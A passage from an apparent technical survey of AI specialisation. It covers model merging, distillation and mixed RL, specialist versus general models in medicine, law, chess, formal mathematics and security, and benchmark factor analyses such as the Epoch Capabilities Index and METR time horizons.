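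The third route needs only the base model and the specialists trained from it. The developer subtracts the base weights from each specialist's weights to find what training changed, scales those changes, and adds them all to the base:

merged = base + sum of kᵢ × (specialistᵢ − base)

Here kᵢ sets how much specialist i contributes to the merged model. The calculation takes minutes on ordinary processors, but choosing good values of k requires testing the merged models.

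For example, a network might have only two weights, 2.0 and 5.0. Training one copy on maths changes them to 2.4 and 5.3, and training another on code changes them to 2.0 and 4.7. The maths changes are +0.4 and +0.3, and the code changes are 0 and −0.3. With k = 1 for both specialists, these changes are added in full to the original weights, giving 2.4 and 5.0. The first weight keeps its whole change because only maths training moved it. The changes to the second weight cancel, so the merged model loses whatever each specialist had learned there. Simple averaging, with k = 0.5, also halves the change to the first weight, giving 2.2 and 5.0.

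This dilution is serious with five specialists. For the model with 8 billion weights, Wu and colleagues found that simple averaging scored 43.9, barely above the base model's 42.0. Adding the same changes with k = 0.6 scored 53.7, almost equal to the specialists' 53.8. But as k rose from 0.3 to 1.0, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to more than 7,000. The share of answers in which the model wrote out its reasoning, in a mode meant to prevent this, also rose from almost none to about 66%.

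Other methods try to limit cancellation. TIES, for example, discards small changes, picks one direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. If the code specialist had changed the second weight by −0.2 instead of −0.3, TIES would keep the +0.3 from maths and drop the −0.2. In *Model Merging by Output Space Projection*, Evans notes that simple rules often work well, but it is not always clear when or why. Evans chooses the scaling factors by minimising the merged model's error on a set of example inputs, which gave lower error than several standard rules.

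Changes appear to cancel out across a whole network less often than the example might suggest. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), specialists from different fields changed many of the same weights. Of the weights that at least one of two specialists had changed, both had changed about 47%, compared with 18% expected by chance. But the changes did not systematically oppose each other. Wu and colleagues measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. At a middle layer of the 8-billion-weight model, the similarity was 0.051 for maths and science, and within about 0.002 of zero for every pair that included instruction following or agent work.

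Merging works less well with small models and with some combinations of specialists. Xie and colleagues found that it recovered 99.0% of the specialists' gains in models with 8 billion weights, but 87.3% in models with 1.7 billion. Across four models, it recovered 96.6% when the specialists covered maths, instruction following and agent work, and 87.9% when all three did agent tasks. The lower figure for similar specialists seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues, whose merged models kept skills in maths and science, two related fields, especially well. Specialists in related fields probably merge well when training moves their weights in similar directions, and badly when their tasks need the same weights to do different things.

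### Direct comparisons of the routes

Two studies compared all three routes using the same fields and starting models. The scores are averages over eight tests in Wu and colleagues' study and nine in *To Mix or To Merge*. The column for specialists includes each specialist's results only from its own field.

| Study and model size | Before RL | Specialists | Mixed RL | On-policy distillation | Weight arithmetic |
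|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 4 billion weights | 57.0 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8 billion weights | 42.0 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| *To Mix or To Merge*, 4 billion weights | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.0 |

No method of combining specialists is consistently best, and the differences between methods are small compared with the gains from RL itself. The score of 61.0 for weight arithmetic is slightly inflated, because it is the highest score among several merging rules on the same tests.

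The methods differ more within individual fields than their averages suggest. In the 8-billion-weight model, mixed RL scored 47.2 on the 2026 AIME maths competition, while the maths specialist scored 39.9 and the distilled student 41.0. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the distilled student matched its teacher's 42.8, while mixed RL scored 37.9 and weight arithmetic 37.0. Distillation preserved the skills most evenly, while the other methods gained in maths and lost in instruction following.

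Mixed RL took the least compute to produce one model from scratch. For the smaller model, Wu and colleagues used 3,042 GPU-hours for mixed RL, compared with 5,220 to train the five specialists and another 741 to distill them. In *To Mix or To Merge*, mixed RL took 58.3% of the GPU-hours needed for specialists and distillation. When the team shortened the specialists' training to roughly match the mixed run's compute, the merged model averaged only 57.0. Once a developer has the specialists, however, combining them by weight arithmetic takes almost no further compute.

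Mixed RL may also do damage that ordinary tests miss. *To Mix or To Merge* tested how well each model could judge whether its own reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The mixed model scored 58.1, compared with 83.3 before RL, 81.0 after distillation and 82.3 after weight merging. The paper interprets this as a sign of interference between fields. But the mixed model trained for 1,000 steps and each specialist for 400, so the longer training may be partly responsible.

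### What the recipes imply about interference and transfer

If developers need to train specialists first, that suggests fields interfere when a model learns them together. DeepSeek and Xiaomi both give this interference as a reason for their methods. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, distillation avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed RL or weight merging.

The controlled comparisons offer only limited support. *To Mix or To Merge* found little interference, and its mixed model beat the average of the specialists. In experiments by Xie and colleagues on four models, mixed RL recovered 92% to 104% of the specialists' gains. Some fields did interfere with each other. In the smaller model that Wu and colleagues used, training on instruction following alone cut the score on a tool-use test by 9.8 points. The models in these studies had at most 8 billion weights and trained on no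 more than five fields, so interference could be worse at the scale of DeepSeek-V4.

Developers also have practical reasons to train specialists separately. Teams can work in parallel, each with its own rewards and training methods, and can improve one specialist without retuning a joint run. DeepSeek found that maths training benefited from a weak penalty, or none, for drifting from the starting model, while other fields needed different settings. The popularity of specialists is therefore fairly weak evidence that skills interfere with each other during training.

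If a student matches all its teachers, as MiMo-V2-Flash does in most of the fields it covers, that is good evidence that one set of weights can hold all the skills. If mixed RL then does worse than distillation on the same network, the problem is how the network learns, not how much it can hold. The skills may have fitted together easily because the specialists had not moved far from the base model. With 32 attempts per problem, the combined models that Wu and colleagues tested did no better on AIME problems than the base model. On maths, at least, RL had mostly made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach.

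Neither result shows that the skills help one another, and the same is true of the robot-arm experts that Reed and colleagues distilled into one network. MiMo-V2-Flash outscored its maths teacher by 0.2 points on AIME 2025, but either chance or the added reward for correct answers could explain the difference. For evidence that skills help one another, a model trained in several fields would have to beat a maths specialist without getting more maths training.

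The mixed model with 8 billion weights beat the maths specialist by 6.5 points on AIME 2025, even though its training drew fewer maths problems (25,800 versus 38,400). However, it trained for 800 steps and the specialist for 300, so some of the gain may come from longer training of any kind. With 4 billion weights, the mixed model beat the specialist by only 0.7 points.

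## Tests of specialist models against general ones

Wu and colleagues could compare specialists with merged models fairly because they had trained both from the same base model. Most published comparisons instead test a specialist product from one company and a general model from another on the same tasks, with the same scoring. These comparisons are useful for choosing a model for those tasks, but they show little about why one did better.

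### What these comparisons often fail to hold fixed

Specialist and general models usually differ in size and age. Few hospitals or start-ups can afford to train a network as large as OpenAI's, and a specialist built on last year's base model is tested against this year's general models. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medically tuned models did no better than several general ones. According to the paper, this result does not show that medical tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in generation and scale of training.

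The tools around a model can also affect its score. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tests models on proofs about software in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. General models used an external loop to repair proofs the Lean compiler had rejected, while specialist provers used their own feedback loops. A difference in scores could therefore come from the loops instead of the models.

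Models may also use very different amounts of computing power per answer. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists results from January 2026 on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a university maths competition. The specialist Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 and the general model GPT-5 solved 28. But Goedel-Prover-V2 had 184 attempts at each problem, while GPT-5 had one attempt with ten tool calls.

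Finally, the test questions may have been in a model's training data. This probably favours general models, which are trained on more of the web, although specialist models are often trained on public exam questions too.

### Early specialists in finance and medicine

In 2023, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights, on text that was about half financial and half general. It beat open models of similar size on financial tests. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4 outscored it on several of the same tests, including questions that required calculations from company reports.

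Medicine followed a similar course. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions styled on the US medical licensing exam. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 without further training, using a method called Medprompt. As *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* explains, Medprompt picks relevant examples for each question, has the model write out its reasoning, and combines answers given with the options in different orders. The extra calls to the model make each answer more expensive, so this comparison wasn't on equal terms either.

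### Two medical studies with opposite results

In June 2026, two studies tested OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions, against leading general models. One found it clearly worse and the other clearly better.

Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published the unfavourable study in *Nature Medicine*. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores, which include a second specialist tool, UpToDate Expert AI:

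| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 500 questions | 97.4% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| HealthBench, 500 items (out of 100) | 79.3 | 88 | 77 | 62.6 | 61.3 |

Claude answered three more MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence. The gap was much larger on HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians. The general models also did better on 100 real clinical queries. Twelve clinicians rated those answers without knowing which model had written them.

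In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions, again without knowing which tool had written each answer. Each tool's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

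The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. The NYU team took its real queries from a hospital's ChatGPT system, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. In each study, the side whose users had supplied the questions won. But this can't explain the HealthBench result, where Feng and colleagues also found OpenEvidence ahead, by 14.1 points in accuracy on a sample of 187 questions.

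Differences in grading could explain more of the disagreement between the two studies. On HealthBench, the NYU study used a panel of three AI models as judges, while Feng and colleagues used physicians. But AI judges given the same pairs of answers as the physicians generally agreed with them about the best model, so AI judging alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Length also affected the ratings. Every model did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. This may explain why GPT-5.5 came last, but not why OpenEvidence beat Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

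Both studies also raise concerns about bias. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, emailing 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 finished it. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company accused the NYU team of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the team had asked for access to OpenEvidence's system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, who led the team, stood by the study and its disclosures. Two outside experts told Spichak that the 100 real queries were the most compelling part of the NYU study, though one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought the ranking would favour general models because they write more fluently.

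Neither study can show what medical training does for a model, because OpenEvidence has not published its base model or training method. Its product could be a general model with good medical search and careful formatting.

The result can also depend on which general model a study picks. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared Doctorina, a specialised clinical system, with four general models on 149 complete primary-care cases. Doctorina scored 89.4 out of 100 for choosing diagnostic tests, slightly below Claude Opus (90.3) but far above Gemini (72.1) and the physicians in the study (66.9).

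### The effect of medical training on a given model

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of medical training. They ran 61 models on 19 medical tests with checkable answers and compared medical models with the general models they were tuned from. Each model's score was a weighted average of how often it beat the others. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, against 0.461 for its general counterpart, Gemma 3 27B. The 4-billion-weight versions scored 0.378 and 0.321, respectively.

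The best general models still scored much higher, with Gemini 3 Pro at 0.663 and GPT-5.1 at 0.640. Medical training improved a given model but did not make up for a large difference in general ability. It may also help less when the base model is already strong. Baichuan-M3, a medical model with 235 billion weights, scored 0.598, slightly below its general base model's 0.603, though it did better on open-ended questions.

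The benefit of specialist training seems to depend on how closely the task resembles that training. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialists often won on the image types they had trained on, but that light tuning of the general models often changed the outcome. On photographs of wounds, *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) reports 72.5% for ChatGPT and 62.1% for Claude, and neither version of MedGemma beat plain Gemma 3. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma classified specific disorders better than nearly all the general models, but it scored 81.7% on treatment planning, compared with 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

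### Law, investment and programming

In early 2026, the legal AI company Harvey worked with Fireworks AI to tune Kimi 2.6, a cheap Chinese general model, for legal work. They ran it on legal tasks, discarded its wrong answers, and trained it on the correct ones. According to *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, a Financial Times column by Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), the model's performance rose by nearly 40% and reached the level of frontier models at an eleventh of the cost. But Anthropic had released a new Opus model a few days before the companies published their results, and the new model retook the lead on the same tests.

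The investment firm Bridgewater may have found a longer-lasting advantage. Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines first wrote detailed instructions for existing models, but accuracy stopped improving just below 80%. They then tuned a Chinese open model on how Bridgewater's own investors solved problems. The tuned model reached 85%, with almost 30% fewer errors than frontier models and at a fourteenth of the cost. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor suggest that this lead could last because general models have no access to the firm's private judgements. Companies chose and ran both tests on their own products, so outside replication would be valuable.

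The comparison in programming is better matched, because GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 are OpenAI models of the same generation, tested at the same reasoning effort. GPT-5.2-Codex, the programming specialist, led by less than two points on each of the three programming tests. Specialisation by then improved OpenAI's results very little, probably because the company had also trained its general model heavily on code.

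### Chess

In chess, specialist programs are still far ahead of general ones. Stockfish, a program that searches through possible moves, is much stronger than any human player and runs on an ordinary computer. General language models have often struggled even to follow the rules. On a large set of beginner puzzles, a network with just 25 million weights, trained only on chess puzzles, outscored recent language models tuned for chess.

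Low chess scores can partly reflect how researchers ask for a move. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes tests in which most language models played terribly, but an older model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, did not. The proposed explanation was that this model continues a text, such as a record of a game, while the others had to answer in a chat, which seemed to make their moves much worse.

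A general training method can work well in chess without producing a general model. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, but it needed a separate set of weights for each game. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6.

### Formal mathematics

In formal mathematics, a computer checks each proof, so graders can't favour a fluent answer. General models have recently overtaken the specialists here. The table combines results from Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, and Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*:

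| Test | Specialist prover | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Lean-IMO-Bench, 30 easier problems, 128 separate attempts | Goedel-Prover-V2: 10.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 20.0% |
| The same problems, one attempt with up to 20 corrections | Goedel-Prover-V2: 6.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 36.6% |
| FATE-X, 100 advanced algebra problems | Leanstral 1.5: 34% | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 43%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 90% |
| FC100-solved, 100 research problems with known solutions | AlphaProof: 50% | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 64%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 78% |

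The second row suggests one reason for the change. Gemini improved when it could read the compiler's errors and try again, while Goedel-Prover-V2 did not. Kung and colleagues argue that using this feedback depends on following instructions, tracking a long context and revising, skills that a prover trained only to write proofs may lack. *LAMP* (2026) reviews research suggesting that specialist provers also do worse in unfamiliar areas of mathematics.

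Better software around the models explains much of the rest. Moalla and colleagues built h1, a simple loop in which a model edits a proof, sees the errors at once, searches a library of known results, and repeats this until the proof passes or the budget runs out. With a limit of $20 per problem, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 of 100 PutnamBench problems in h1, but only 18 in an earlier loop that made it rewrite the whole proof each time. GPT-5's January score of 28 out of 672 is therefore a poor measure of what general models could do, and by October GPT-5.5 in h1 had solved 670.

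Old competition problems may appear in training data, and Moalla and colleagues say they cannot measure how much this helped the models. Newer problems reduce this concern, because they chose models that predate either the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

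A general model may also have had a lot of specialist training. DeepSeek made its V4 models by distilling more than ten specialist models. The win over Leanstral is therefore evidence that a merged model can beat a dedicated one, but not that training outside mathematics helped.

### Security skills that Anthropic says it did not train

Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The article attributes the model's skill at security to training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. OpenAI, by contrast, said in February 2026 that it had directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities.

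The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview had stronger cyber capabilities than earlier frontier models and could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The newer version also outperformed GPT-5.5 in those tests. But sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of other security tests.

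OpenAI's results offer some indirect support for Anthropic's account. If GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI trained directly to find vulnerabilities, GPT-5.2 had no such training. It still scored 67.7% on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into deliberately weak software. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6%, but it also scored 15 points higher than GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench, so better general computer skills may explain part of its improvement in security.

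A model described as "not trained on security" was probably still pretrained on vulnerability reports, security patches and explanations of past attacks. Training in programming also teaches a model to find bugs, and many vulnerabilities are bugs that an attacker can exploit. If Anthropic's account is right, Mythos is a good example of transfer from programming to a closely related field, but weak evidence of transfer between unrelated ones.

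Outsiders can't verify the account. They would need to search the training data and the list of RL tasks, or compare Mythos with a copy trained without any security material. Anthropic could have left out tasks labelled as security and still included many programming tasks that exercise the same skills.

### Training behind the recent proofs

General models have also proved new mathematical results. In tests by Moalla and colleagues, h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol settled eight of 236 formal statements listed as open problems, including one about the existence of a particular highly entangled quantum state. The system also found mistakes in the list. For example, it disproved a version of the Poincaré conjecture because the formal statement had left out a condition. For its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents, which exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours.

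A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, so these results are good evidence against simple contamination. They are not evidence that models became good at maths without being trained on it. Amodei said that RL began with maths competitions, and DeepSeek trained maths specialists before merging them. OpenAI has not disclosed how much Lean or research mathematics it used to train its models.

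The proofs are better evidence that many skills can be merged into one model than that skills transfer between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol also writes documents and programs for ordinary customers, so a model that settles open problems doesn't have to be a maths specialist. This argument is weaker for an internal model, because outsiders can't tell whether the developer gave it extra training in mathematics.

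### The economic case for small models

A specialist can be worth using even if a general model would score higher. An article republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly describes several small specialists. LiteResearcher, with 4 billion weights, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search tests. Terminus-4B carries out command-line work for a larger model without lowering the larger model's performance. The Docling models, which turn PDFs into text, start at 258 million weights. A company can run models this small on its own computers, which gives it more control over private data and the format of answers.

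Tuning has also become cheap, largely because of a method called LoRA. The developer leaves a grid of weights W fixed, trains two much thinner grids, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin grids have a width of 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B and A form an add-on small enough to move between hosting companies that already run the base model.

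Whether a specialist model pays off depends on how long it stays useful. If tuning costs $100,000 and saves two cents per answer, the developer breaks even after 5 million answers, which takes 100 days at 50,000 answers a day. By the time Harvey's results came out, a newer general model had already overtaken Harvey's specialist model in quality. Harvey's model was still much cheaper, so it could be worthwhile for work that doesn't need the best answer.

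Small or open models aren't always cheaper per answer, because some generate far more text. Warner and colleagues found that GLM-4.7, an open model, used more than five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 and scored slightly lower. They estimated that it also cost more per question than the most efficient frontier models. Specialisation can reduce this cost. Baichuan-M3 was noticeably cheaper to run than the general model it was built on, which wrote much longer reasoning.

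Small specialist models are especially useful when a task follows local rules. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 100 million weights, trained on one hospital's records, sorted patients' requests better than a general model and a medical model with about 7 billion weights each. The larger models had seen none of those records, so the comparison was unequal, as the paper acknowledges. Still, a hospital that already has such records would have good reason to train a model on them.

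### Models of proteins and weather

Some specialist models have no general rival because their data are not language. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from known protein structures to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, trained on 39 years of weather data, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

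A language model could describe a protein or explain a forecast, but it would probably be a poor choice for computing the positions of thousands of atoms or the wind at every point on a global grid. It can instead run a specialist model as a tool. This may look to the user like one general system, although the scientific skill is in the specialist model's separate weights.

### Specialised systems built around a general model

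A developer can also specialise the software around a general model without changing the model's weights. In November 2026, a system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing open problem in quantum computing. The Quantum Insider reported that the system ran on a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. The mathematical ability may have come mostly from the model, mostly from the software around it, or from the combination. Finding out would require running the same model in a simple loop with the same budget.

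LEAP, which Kung and colleagues built around Gemini 3.1 Pro, breaks a theorem into smaller claims and stores each one it proves so that other parts of the search can reuse it. It solved 56.7% of the harder problems on Lean-IMO-Bench, and 40.0% without the shared store. Aristotle, a system with specially trained components, solved 20.0%.

Moalla and colleagues argue that a simple loop usually does as well as an elaborate system if the model has enough time. They tested such a loop, h1, on five open problems against AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with the specialist model AlphaProof. With the same Gemini model, h1 succeeded in 82.5% of attempts at an average cost of $121 per success, while AlphaProof Nexus succeeded in 76% at $317. AlphaProof Nexus also solved a sixth problem, on which all sixteen attempts by h1 failed.

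The advantage of a specialised system can also disappear when a new general model comes out. A system called MerLean solved ten of 23 graduate-level theorems with Claude Opus 4.7, and h1 solved nine with the same model. With Opus 4.8, h1 solved thirteen. MerLean would probably have improved too, but Moalla and colleagues did not test it with the newer model.

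## Whether test scores in different fields rise together

If skills transfer between fields, a model that is unusually good at maths should tend to be good at other things too. Researchers can check this without training anything, by comparing the published scores of many models on many benchmarks (standard tests). Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the others, and this pattern is more consistent than it is for people taking different mental tests. But the same pattern would appear even if no skill transferred, because developers usually improve their models in every field at once.

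### From a table of scores to a general factor

The data form a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The researcher rescales each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns.

Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. Suppose three benchmarks, in maths, law and programming, correlate with each other at 0.8. Each has a variance of 1, so the total is 3. The first component weights them equally and has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is 87% of the total. If the correlations were 0.5, it would account for 67%. With no correlation, each of the three components would still account for 33%, so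 the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks.

When the first component in a principal component analysis (PCA) gives every benchmark a positive weight, researchers call it a general factor. Many of them prefer factor analysis, which models each score as a mixture of a few underlying abilities plus an error specific to that benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains that PCA treats all variation as shared, while factor analysis separates out variation specific to one benchmark, such as the effect of an oddly worded instruction. Some studies therefore report a share of all the variance, and others report a share of only the variance that the benchmarks have in common.

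The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. One common rule, parallel analysis, keeps only the factors larger than those found in a table of random numbers with the same shape as the table of scores, while other rules keep more.

### What the studies found

In the first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than a single dominant one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. The sample of 29 models and 27 tasks was small for this method, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

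Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample and found a strong general factor. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Part of that gap arises because the tests were long and models don't get tired, so the scores contained little random error. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also quite similar. None measured spatial ability, and three tests of general knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more.

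Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, connected the general factor to computing power. They grouped models into families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, whose members share a training recipe. Within a family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

ability = a × log(compute) + b

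Each doubling of compute therefore adds about the same amount of ability, while a and b differ between families. Ruan and colleagues then used scores on simple benchmarks to predict scores on harder ones. They accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent using data from models weaker than GPT-3.5. The method can forecast scores even if skills don't transfer, because it only requires that scores keep moving together.

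Newer studies mostly find that one factor dominates. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate entry. Parallel analysis kept one factor, and four benchmarks of economically useful work, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, did not form a separate one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also report a single factor.

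Two analyses found less unity among test scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a broader mix of tests, including video, games and operating a computer, and the first component explained only about half the variance in scores. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) kept eight factors, partly because their rule required the factors to account for 85% of the variance.

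| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor: 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component: nearly 80%; first three: about 97% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors: at least 85% together |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | First component: about half |
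| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Largest factor: 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Single factor: 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component: 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component: 79.4% |

These percentages add little information beyond the average correlation. In Zhu's data the average was 0.79, and twelve benchmarks that all correlated with each other at exactly 0.79 would have a first component that explains 81% of the variance.

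The number of factors depends heavily on the researcher's choices. Kearns found one dominant factor when assuming that scores rise in a straight line with ability. After rescaling the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, Kearns found two factors of similar size (41% and 37% of the shared variance). But when Zhu made a similar adjustment, the single factor became even more dominant. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that studies disagree because their samples don't meet the method's requirements, such as a set of tests broad enough to cover the abilities in question.

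Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for models released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. However, the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so one unusual model could have changed the second a lot. Older benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most score near 100%, which can lower correlations without any change in the models. Zhu's newer and larger sample shows no obvious decline.

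### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark scores into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It draws on more than 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = logistic(slope × (model ability − benchmark difficulty))

The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an ability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

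Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test if results from other models link their tests. Chess ratings can similarly compare players who have never played each other. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula, introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), assumes that a single ability determines a model's expected score on every benchmark, though it assumes no relationship between performance and training compute. If one model has a higher ECI than another, it should do better on everything, and the formula treats any exception as noise. As Epoch AI acknowledges, a highly specialised model may therefore get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch also publishes separate indices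 for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 might perform on maths benchmarks like one with an ECI of 160.

The index also can't show how large a step in ability is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of a point. A gain from 130 to 140 counts the same as one from 140 to 150, but the two may not be equally useful or equally hard to achieve.

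A single index loses some information, though perhaps not much. Zhu left out each benchmark in turn and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven. For the four economic benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks slightly better. This advantage held only with linear prediction methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

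*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single ability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent work and older question-answering tests. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. But the data included human test-takers, whose strengths differ greatly from those of models, so the improvement doesn't show that models differ from one another in four ways. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced the same four axes only after the team added assumptions, including that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones.

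### Uneven abilities

Comparing models with people shows how uneven the models' abilities are. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models do the opposite. In the four-axis analysis, the best models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge by August 2026, but human experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles.

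The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. The calculation resembles the ECI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. With the typical slope METR used, a model that succeeds on half of 100-minute tasks would succeed on about 35% of 200-minute ones.

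METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this method to nine benchmarks. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition maths and science questions. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in software and reasoning.

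These estimates are rough, because METR had to estimate human times for many tasks and often had only a model's overall score. The levels are also out of date, since GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, has now matched people at operating a desktop computer on OSWorld-Verified. But METR still expects large differences between fields. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude. OpenAI has also reported that its agents succeed far more often at some kinds of research task than at others.

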